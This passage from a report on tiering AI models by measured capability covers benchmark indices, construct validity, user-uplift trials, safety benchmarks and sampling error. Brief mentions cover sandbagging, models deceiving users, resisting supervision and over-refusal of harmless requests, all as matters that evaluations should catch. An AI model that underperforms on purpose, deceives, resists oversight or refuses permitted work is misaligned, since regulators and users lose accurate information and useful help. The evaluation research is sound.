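Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, counting GPT-4o. One of them is o1-mini, a small model that ranks third here. SB 1047's compute threshold would almost certainly have missed it, which is a good reason to measure capability directly.

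DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 7% on GPQA-diamond, far below the 25% that random guessing would earn on four-option questions. In this test set-up, it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this failure and call the table a proof of concept. The table also lists a score of 73% on the hardest mathematics problems for the small, old Llama 2 7B, slightly above o1-preview. That can't be right, and it may be one of the gaps that they filled with statistical estimates. A regulator would need someone to look for implausible scores before calculating anything.

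The proposal also includes a simpler alternative to PCA, in which every test has equal weight or the regulator sets the weights. A plain average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as PCA does, and a developer or a judge can follow it without knowing statistics.

### Sparing weak models the full battery

Most models are far below the top tier, so the proposal starts with the cheapest tests. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The others are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this stage go on to the remaining tests, including the expensive ones for agents, and receive an overall score. The percentages are illustrative.

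In the proposal's data, MMLU-Pro alone removes 19 of the 33 models. The next two tests remove three more if failing either is enough, or one more if a model must fail both (the proposal's wording allows either reading). None of the removed models scores above GPT-4o, so the screening saves effort without reducing accuracy here.

DeepSeek-R1 shows the danger of a stepwise screen, which would have dropped it at the first step for scoring 50% on MMLU-Pro. A faulty first test ends the process before anyone has results from the rest of the battery, which would make the strange score stand out. Developers usually publish their own MMLU-Pro scores, so the regulator could at least check a surprisingly low result against those.

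### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues also changed the data in several ways to see how much the models' ranking changed. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.913 means that 23 pairs switched order.

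| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points on every score | 0.966 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 |
| One of the four tests removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two tests removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed before calculating the weights | 0.978 (average) |
| 30 models removed | 0.813 (average) |

The study reports two values for noise of 10 points, 0.72 and 0.82. It concludes that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes.

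That is fair for the whole ranking, from Llama 2 to o3-mini, but a regulator cares most about the few models near the threshold. Mistral Large misses it by 0.05 and would have crossed it with fewer than two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond. Even the mildest noise in the robustness test typically moves a model's overall score by about 0.13, more than twice that gap. Tau can therefore be high even if luck plays a large part in which models near the threshold cross it.

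### What remains of the basket in 2026

These tests are too easy for the models of 2026. Perfect marks on all four would give a score of 4.90, and o3-mini already had 3.11 in early 2025, which leaves 1.8 points for all the progress since then. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval could no longer separate leading models by May 2025, and they expected MMLU-Pro to follow soon.

The reference model, GPT-4o, became outdated just as quickly. By July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice. In September 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-4o has an index value of about 129, and every model released in 2026 has at least 142. A threshold at GPT-4o's level would now put all of those 2026 models in a tier meant for only the most advanced.

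The proposal's procedure has held up better than its specific choices. A regulator can still use the conditions for choosing tests, the fixed testing conditions, the named reference model and the practice of running cheap tests before expensive ones. The proposal also provides for replacing tests every six months, but each replacement changes the formula, so scores from the old and new batteries are not on the same scale. A regulator would have to run the new tests on last year's models to compare them with this year's. PCA also needs a result for every model on every test, which is hard to maintain when hundreds of models are released and withdrawn.

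### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Examination boards have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different papers. They use item response theory, which jointly estimates the difficulty of the test and the ability of the student. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied a similar idea to AI models, and Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI likens the result to Elo ratings in chess, where both players and puzzles can have a rating.

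According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D the test's difficulty and a the test's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. For a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should get about 73% and one with an ability of 130 about 27%.

The slope describes how sharply the test separates models. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep test distinguishes well between models near its difficulty but gives almost no information about the rest, which all score close to 0% or 100%.

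Models that take both an old and a new test let us place the two tests on the same scale. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the old one has a difficulty of 120. An early model takes only the old test and scores 50%, so its ability is also 120. A later model scores 88% on the old test, which places its ability at 140, and 27% on the new one. A score of 27% puts the model 10 points below the test's difficulty, so the new test has a difficulty of 150. A third model takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is 160. It is 40 points ahead of the early model, even though the two have no test in common.

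Epoch AI combines results for many models and tests at once, using 41 tests as of mid-2026 (*Overview*). A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because a score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how far the model's capability is above or below the test's difficulty. The calculation uses only test results, not release dates or training compute. It now also uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for every model and test. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly.

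| Model | Released | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
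| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

These are Epoch AI's figures from 1 September 2026. DeepSeek-R1 is near the bottom of the Joint Research Centre's table but well above GPT-4o here. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Fable 5. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

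Since September 2024 the highest value has risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the best models need about eleven months to go from 20% to 80% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI and two and a half years on one like WeirdML. This fits Epoch AI's observation that tests tend to saturate within one to three years. A regulator who adopts such an index can retire old tests and keep the same scale if enough models take both the old tests and their replacements.

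### No zero and no danger point

The index has no natural zero, and the size of a point is arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 points to every model and every test would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the zero and the point size by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is therefore not twice as capable as one at 80, although a gain of ten points should mean the same anywhere on the scale.

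No value of the index marks the point where models become dangerous, because its inputs are test scores, which don't show when a model could help someone build a weapon. Epoch AI makes index values less abstract by converting them back into expected scores on particular tests. When the index was new, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Such conversions help describe a threshold, but someone still has to show separately that models above it can cause the harm in question.

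Existing scores can also shift a little, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison. A rule that uses a number from the index would have to specify the index version, or name a reference model and let the number change with that model's score.

### One general score or one for each hazard

A single score works well only if a model's abilities rise together. They mostly do, but the exceptions can change the order of the leading models. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, but Lee gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 gets 167.

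To score a model in mathematics or software, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's ability using only the tests in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with an overall score of 160.

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a general score reflects hacking skill only to the extent that it correlates with the capabilities the index does test. Epoch AI therefore added 34 cybersecurity tests and calculated a separate cyber score. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general score. In an analysis with about fifteen cyber tests, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.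 For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, that finding matters more than the model's place in a general ranking.

Because Epoch AI scales all the field scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, they can't show whether AI in general is improving faster at hacking than at other things. They can still show that one model jumped ahead in cybersecurity.

The case against relying on a general score is strongest for narrow models. A model trained only on genetic sequences might be very good at predicting how a mutation changes a virus, but it could not read an exam question. It would get −5.25 from the Joint Research Centre formula, the lowest possible score, and leave the stepwise screen at the first step. Epoch AI's index wouldn't list it because it would lack the four usable scores. A chatbot with extra training in virology could take all the tests, but its gain would show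 up in only a few. In a plain average of 41 tests, going from 20% to 80% on one test adds less than 1.5 percentage points.

Companies tend to set a separate safety threshold for each hazard. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how AI developers specify the level of cyber capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests would be useless for assessing biological capabilities.

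Separate scores have drawbacks, however. Each rests on fewer tests, as few as two in Epoch AI's system, so it is noisier than the general score. Each hazard also needs its own experts and test material. Separate scores miss hazards that nobody has thought of, whereas a general score would probably still rise if a new model were capable enough to cause one. A general score is the natural indicator for the EU's top tier, which the law defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A scheme that targets particular harms should add hazard scores and place a model in a higher tier if any one of them is high.

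### Testing whether a model is general at all

The model branch of the AI Act applies only to general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality". An overall average can't establish this, because high scores in one field can make up for low scores in another. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the same Joint Research Centre series, presents a test of generality.

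They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities based partly on research into human intelligence and select four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They leave out abilities such as navigation and controlling a body, which a model can lack and still be useful for many tasks. They concede that other selections would be defensible.

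Next, a language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. The resulting collection has more than 16,000 questions. A question about train timetables, for example, might demand little comprehension but a lot of logic. To measure a model's logic, evaluators use only questions that demand at least as much logic as any other ability, so a failure probably reflects weak logic. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's formula uses the same 50% point, but here the difficulty comes from rating what a question demands rather than from how other models did on it.

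Burden and colleagues would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in ten could solve a question at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3. At level 5, evaluators would need about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer. They would therefore have to extrapolate the upper levels, which matter most for the strongest models.

A regulator then needs a rule for combining the domain scores. The arithmetic mean divides their sum by the number of scores, n. The geometric mean takes the nth root of their product, and the harmonic mean averages their reciprocals and inverts the result. For a model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1, these give 4.0, 3.3 and 2.5, while a model that scores 4 in every domain gets 4.0 under all three. The harmonic mean therefore penalizes uneven scores the most. A regulator could also require a minimum score in every domain, or in three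 of the four.

The choice of mean doesn't affect the outcome for the 15 language models in the study, because each model scores about the same under all three. OpenAI's o1, for example, gets 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19. The choice of threshold has a large effect. Eight models average at least 3.5, four reach 4.0, and only o1 reaches 4.5. Burden and colleagues find that 4.0 matches people's intuitions about generality and name GPT-4o as a model that qualifies. But their table gives GPT-4o an arithmetic mean of 3.90, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passes with 4.13. A threshold of 4.0 on the average looks slightly too high, since few people would call the small model general-purpose but not GPT-4o.

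The two studies also differ on averaging. Burden and colleagues reject plain averages of test scores because tests differ in difficulty and in how many points a model can earn by guessing, but the simple version of the Hobbhahn proposal uses a plain average. This does little harm when every model takes the same four tests, but it would be misleading if models took different ones.

A test of generality doesn't cover the narrow biology model. That model would fail in most of the four domains and so fall outside the general-purpose branch, however dangerous its one skill might be. A legislator who wants to cover it needs a separate test of that skill that is enough to place a model in the higher tier.

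## Checking whether the tests measure the capability that matters

A model that passes a medical exam isn't necessarily good at medicine. The exam has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about the ability its designers wanted to measure. Psychologists developed this concept in the 1950s for traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, and AI evaluators face the same difficulty with capabilities. Methods that combine many scores into one number, such as principal component analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index, don't remove this difficulty, because they would produce an equally precise number from badly chosen tests.

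Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from a measurement M to a conclusion I as

M and A → I

where A stands for the extra assumptions that the step needs. Bolder conclusions need more assumptions, and each assumption needs its own evidence. The popular benchmark GSM8K, for example, consists of school mathematics problems. Its scores are good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence that it can reason logically in general.

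### Four questions for a reviewer

Suppose a regulator wants to place models in a higher tier if they can carry out cyberattacks, and someone proposes a set of tests to identify them. A reviewer should first ask whether the tests cover the whole ability (content validity). An attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, move through the victim's network and avoid detection, so a quiz on security terms would leave most of the ability untested.

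Tests of the same ability should also agree (convergent validity). If two teams independently build tests of exploit-writing, both should rank models in roughly the same order. Their rankings should differ from those produced by tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the exploit tests ranked models exactly as a history quiz does, they would probably be measuring something more general than exploit-writing.

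The remaining question is whether scores predict anything outside the test (criterion validity), such as how far each model gets in an authorised attack on a realistic network. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, adds a stricter standard called incremental validity, which requires a test to provide information beyond a general capability score. A hazard test that provides no such information is hard to justify, even if it is well designed.

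### What benchmark designers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how often designers deal with such questions. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and answered 21 questions about each.

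| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Any evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes designers who only argued that their tasks were realistic. Both percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. This gap matters for setting tiers because developers often write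 their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the ability, and measure its parts separately;
- keep other skills from affecting the score;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range;
- explain the limits of any reused material;
- prepare for questions leaking into training data;
- report uncertainty;
- study the errors that models make;
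- argue openly for the benchmark's validity.

A benchmark that reuses a human exam may leave out tasks that matter for a model. AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would be a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers, where language models struggle. Scores also depend on skills other than the one being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model may know an answer but fail to format it. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 scored 7% on GPQA-diamond largely because it left answers unfinished, and very few of its errors were mistakes in the science.

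### Tests that share a name

To find out whether tests agree, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

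The capability tests passed the convergent check but mostly failed the discriminant one. Two reasoning tests rank models in a similar order, but a reasoning test and a knowledge test agree about as closely. Models' answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted these answers for pairs of tests, first giving each model one ability level for both tests and then a separate level for each test. When the pair was a reasoning test and a knowledge test, the separate levels barely improved the predictions. Only summarisation was distinguishable from the other capabilities. A regulator who sees high marks for both "reasoning" and "knowledge" therefore shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

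Reasoning and knowledge could still be distinct abilities in a language model that rise together because developers tend to improve everything at once. Desai and colleagues mention as a limitation that they didn't remove this general trend before comparing tests.

The way a test is marked can affect model rankings more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all other tests, the effect of the concept disappeared. One multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-text tests of refusal. A battery in a single format may therefore partly measure how well models handle that format.

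Some tests seem to measure something other than what they are said to measure. BBQ, for example, is a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so apparent progress on bias may only mean that the model reads more carefully. Mistaking this for a reduction in bias would be serious if the model were used to rank job applicants.

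### One factor and what it stands for

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when nearly all capability tests rank models alike, they may largely be measuring model size rather than one general ability. The data cover 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. The correlation between results on two kinds of puzzle averaged 0.64.

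Kearns used factor analysis, a standard method in psychology, which assumes

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's scores, f its hidden abilities (the factors), L the strength with which each score depends on each ability, and e the error peculiar to each test. Principal component analysis has no separate term for such errors, so they end up in the capability estimates. In the raw scores, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests had in common. The analysis had no information about the size of the models, yet the number of parameters explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

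Testing would be a waste of money if the index measured only model size, because a regulator could simply count parameters. But even a perfect measure of ability should correlate with size, because larger models are generally more capable. Size also leaves about half of the factor's variation unexplained here.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets each ability depend on the logarithm of the parameter count and connects abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve. It finds three sizeable factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. The first is strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks that need some feel for language, and the third in puzzles with many steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an artifact of model size. This is doubtful, because a version in the same thesis with the S-shaped curve but no information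 about size gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so most of the change seems to come from the curve. All three factors still rise with size.

The structured model's predictions are a better test of it. For each kind of puzzle, Kearns estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship on the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for parameter count alone. The structured model predicted better than principal components on 12 of the 19 kinds of puzzle, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in average error came from one kind, puzzles about the timing of events. Both methods had a much clearer advantage over parameter count, predicting better on all 19 kinds, which gives regulators a good reason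 to test models rather than rely on their size.

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that release date plays a similar role to size in a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variation across 12 benchmarks, and release date explained half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the date trend, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the true change could be zero. A general score is more informative for comparing models released within the same few months, because for models released a year apart it will mostly confirm that the newer one is better.

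### Does a capability claim need a theory?

A battery of tests might rank models consistently even if no one can say what it measures. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that consistent rankings aren't enough to justify using a word like "reasoning". People who hear that a model reasons well expect it to behave in many ways like a person who reasons well, and a high score on one test doesn't justify that expectation.

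A nomological network is a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. Freiesleben proposes that designers write this theory down before they build any tests. They might state that reasoning should go together with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. They would then build a test for each narrow task, combine the results into a score for each ability, and check for the expected pattern across many models. If models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, either the tests or the theory would be flawed. It would be unclear from the data which was at fault, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because the methods for designing AI benchmarks are still immature.

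It is less clear where the theory should come from. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human abilities, while accepting that language models may be organised differently. There is already some evidence that they are. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from that theory but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They ended up with a general factor and one mixed factor for reading, writing and knowledge.

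Others would settle for a test that makes useful predictions. The history of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision research for years, supports them, because researchers learned what its scores could predict without needing a full theory of vision. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking also largely held on quite different collections of images. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores justified claims about which model was better, but not about how often a model would be wrong elsewhere.

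Zhu's leaderboard is a comparable case for language models. Four of its benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools over many steps. These four didn't form a separate factor, so by the structural standard they don't measure a separate ability. When Zhu hid the results of one of them and predicted those results from the other eleven benchmarks, a plain average explained 77% of the variation between models, and summarising the eleven scores as three factors explained 81%. This improvement vanished when Zhu used decision trees to make the predictions, so a regulator wouldn't lose much by using the average.

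Prediction of this kind is probably enough for a tier that depends on rank, such as the EU's top tier for general-purpose models, but it is weaker support for a tier that targets a hazard. Zhu predicted test scores from other test scores, and both could be poor guides to what happens outside the leaderboard. A correlation in past models can also fail when a developer trains a model in a new way, for example by giving an ordinary chatbot extra training in virology. An evaluator with a theory of why two abilities go together is more likely to notice when the correlation is about to fail.

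### From a score to a harm

A regulator who raises a model's tier because of a test score is assuming that the score shows the model can do a whole job, that a person with the model can achieve more than the same person without it, and, if the harm requires physical work, that this advantage survives outside the computer. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, compare such an argument to a bridge, which fails if any one span does.

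*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete, real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and architecture. People judged whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anyone relying on ordinary test scores at the time would have expected a much higher rate. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released that August, could fix about three quarters of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

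In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up from 2.5% for the best agents of October 2025. Meanwhile, the general index had risen steadily, from 150 for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra. A steady rise in general ability can produce a jump in test scores if those scores follow an S-shaped curve. If the best agents of October 2025 had about GPT-5's ability, Epoch AI's formula would turn the 16-point rise in the index into a rise from 2.5% to about 21% on a test with a slope of 0.15, which is between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Claude Fable 5.2's score would require about seven more index points, so that model is either well ahead of GPT-6 Astra in general or unusually good at this sort of work.

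In 2025, the tests overstated what agents could do, but their upward trend was a better warning of what came next than the freelance results were. Those results showed almost no ability to do whole jobs, and a regulator who looked only at them might have concluded that the tests were meaningless. Even 41.3% doesn't indicate near-human performance across a job, since neither of the two leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

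*Gain to a user.* *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run from Oxford in which 1,298 members of the public received descriptions of medical problems. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

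| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group. Much of the potential benefit was lost because participants left out details that the model needed or didn't act on a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted the failure. Simulated users are much cheaper than real ones, but this finding is evidence against relying on them to estimate how much a model helps.

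The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from spring 2024. It shows that a gap of about 60 percentage points between a model and its users is possible. The gap may not be the same size for newer models, which may be better at asking for missing details. GPT-4o is more than 30 points below the best models of 2026 on Epoch AI's index.

Many developers worry about the threshold at which a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial so far of whether models help novices with complex biology in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted a series of tasks that resemble steps in work with viruses. Half could use language models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

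Only 5.2% of participants with models and 6.6% of those without finished the core series. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models also needed less time and fewer attempts. Across the tasks, access to a model multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial rules out a huge advantage from mid-2025 models for people like the participants, but it is compatible with either no advantage or a substantial one.

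Models already did very well on written biology tests at the time. Experts write those tests in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask a model or notice when its answer is wrong. This suggests that a trained biologist could get more help from a model than the participants did. A tier based on these test scores may therefore overstate the risk from beginners but be accurate for people with some training.

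Both trials measure the gain to a user much more directly than a test battery can, but each takes months, and developers have released stronger models by the time the results appear. A regulator will therefore usually have a current test score and an outdated trial. The regulator could use them together by repeating a small trial every year or so and checking whether the gap between the model alone and the model with a user is closing.

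No experiment can cover the last step, from a capable user to actual damage. That step depends on how many people want to do harm, what materials they can get and how well potential victims defend themselves.

### What safety benchmarks add

Harm depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, for instance whether it refuses a dangerous request or deceives a user without being asked. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) recommends using safety benchmarks as a "propensity filter" for the EU's top tier, which would pick out models with harmful tendencies even if their general scores are unremarkable.

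Vanschoren proposes testing in two steps. Every general-purpose model would take a cheap set of capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model would then take expensive tests for particular hazards if it did well on the capability tests, showed warning signs in the quick checks, or had a sensitive purpose such as medical diagnosis. Because any one of these conditions is enough, the scheme should miss fewer dangerous models than a capability threshold alone, but it would require more testing.

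The available tests are not quite ready to be used for setting risk tiers. A survey that Vanschoren cites lists 144 safety evaluations, but many are narrow and many contain questions written by a language model. Tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Some of the tests in Vanschoren's overview also measure ability more than tendency. For example, the overview lists METR's time horizon under loss of control, but the length of tasks an agent can complete doesn't show whether it would resist supervision.

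In Desai and colleagues' data, safety tests with the same label often rank models quite differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between tests are often near zero or negative. This may be because a word like "bias" covers many separate problems, in which case no single test could represent them all. Scores on some tests of ethics and unsafe behaviour also correlate with general capability, so a change in score may reflect a more capable model rather than a change in its tendencies.

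Tests of over-refusal are an encouraging exception. They are meant to catch models that refuse harmless requests, and models that do well on refusal tests tend to do badly on them. The two kinds of test measure different things, and a developer can't do well on both by making a model refuse everything.

A bad safety result is a good reason to move a model up a tier, because someone has seen the model do something harmful. A good result is a weaker reason to move it down, because it covers only the prompts in the test. Expert attackers may find other prompts that cause harm, or remove the model's safeguards altogether. Vanschoren therefore wants to supplement fixed benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour.

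### What to expect of a capability battery

| Quantity | How well a battery measures it | Reason | Other evidence to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of models | Well | The order tends to hold on new tests, except between close neighbours | Further tests near the threshold |
| Trend over time | Well | Shared tests can connect old and new models | Repeated trials of real work |
| Floor of ability | Well | A model that reliably solves new problems can do at least that much; a failure may be due to poor test conditions | More effort to bring out the model's best performance |
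| Absolute risk | Poorly | A score is not a probability of harm | Analysis of attackers, defences and past incidents |
| Gain to a user | Poorly | People may get far less out of a model than it achieves alone | Randomised trials with and without the model |
| Reach | Not at all | A model gets the same score with ten users or a hundred million | User and customer counts |
| Safeguards in place | Not at all | Capability tests don't examine filters, monitoring or access controls | Safety benchmarks, red-teaming and inspections |
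| Conditions of use | Not at all | The same model may check spelling or rank job applicants | Information from the firms that deploy it |

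## Errors that put a system on the wrong side of a line

A test with good construct validity can still give a particular model the wrong score. The evaluators may have picked unlucky questions, the model may have seen the answers in training, or its developer may have sought a low score. An error changes the model's tier only if it is larger than the distance between the model's true score and the threshold, so a regulator needs to know each error's likely size as well as its direction.

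### Chance in the choice of questions

Suppose that a regulator's battery has 200 questions, and a model moves into the higher tier if it answers at least 60% of them correctly. The 200 questions are a sample from all those that the designers could have written. A model that would get 62% of that larger pool right belongs in the higher tier, but the sample may contain more than the usual share of questions that it can't answer. The typical size of this error is the standard error,

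SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034

where p is the true rate and n the number of questions. That is 3.4 percentage points, while the model is only 2 points above the threshold. On the usual bell-curve approximation, it will score below 60% about 28% of the time. A model with a true rate of 58% has the same chance of landing above the threshold by luck.

| Questions in the battery | Standard error (points) | Chance that the 62% model scores below 60% |
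|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 39% |
| 200 | 3.4 | 28% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 5% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The risk of misclassifying a model falls much faster as its true rate moves away from the threshold, and a model with a true rate of 70% would fail the 200-question battery only about once in a thousand tries. A regulator can therefore give every model the short battery and keep the extra questions for those that score near the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, which is large enough to rule out weak models but too small to settle a close case.

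All these figures assume that the questions are independent, so that getting one right doesn't make the model more likely to get the next one right. Real batteries often break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about the same text. If the questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the battery is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent questions. With 200 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is 67. The standard error rises to 5.9 points, and the model with a true rate of 62% now falls below the threshold about 37% of the time. An evaluator who ignores the grouping will report an interval that is far too narrow.

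Running the same tasks repeatedly averages out a model's inconsistency but not the luck in choosing the tasks. METR runs each of its software tasks six times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, six runs on each of 30 such tasks, or 180 runs in total, would measure its success rate about as precisely as single runs on 42 different tasks.

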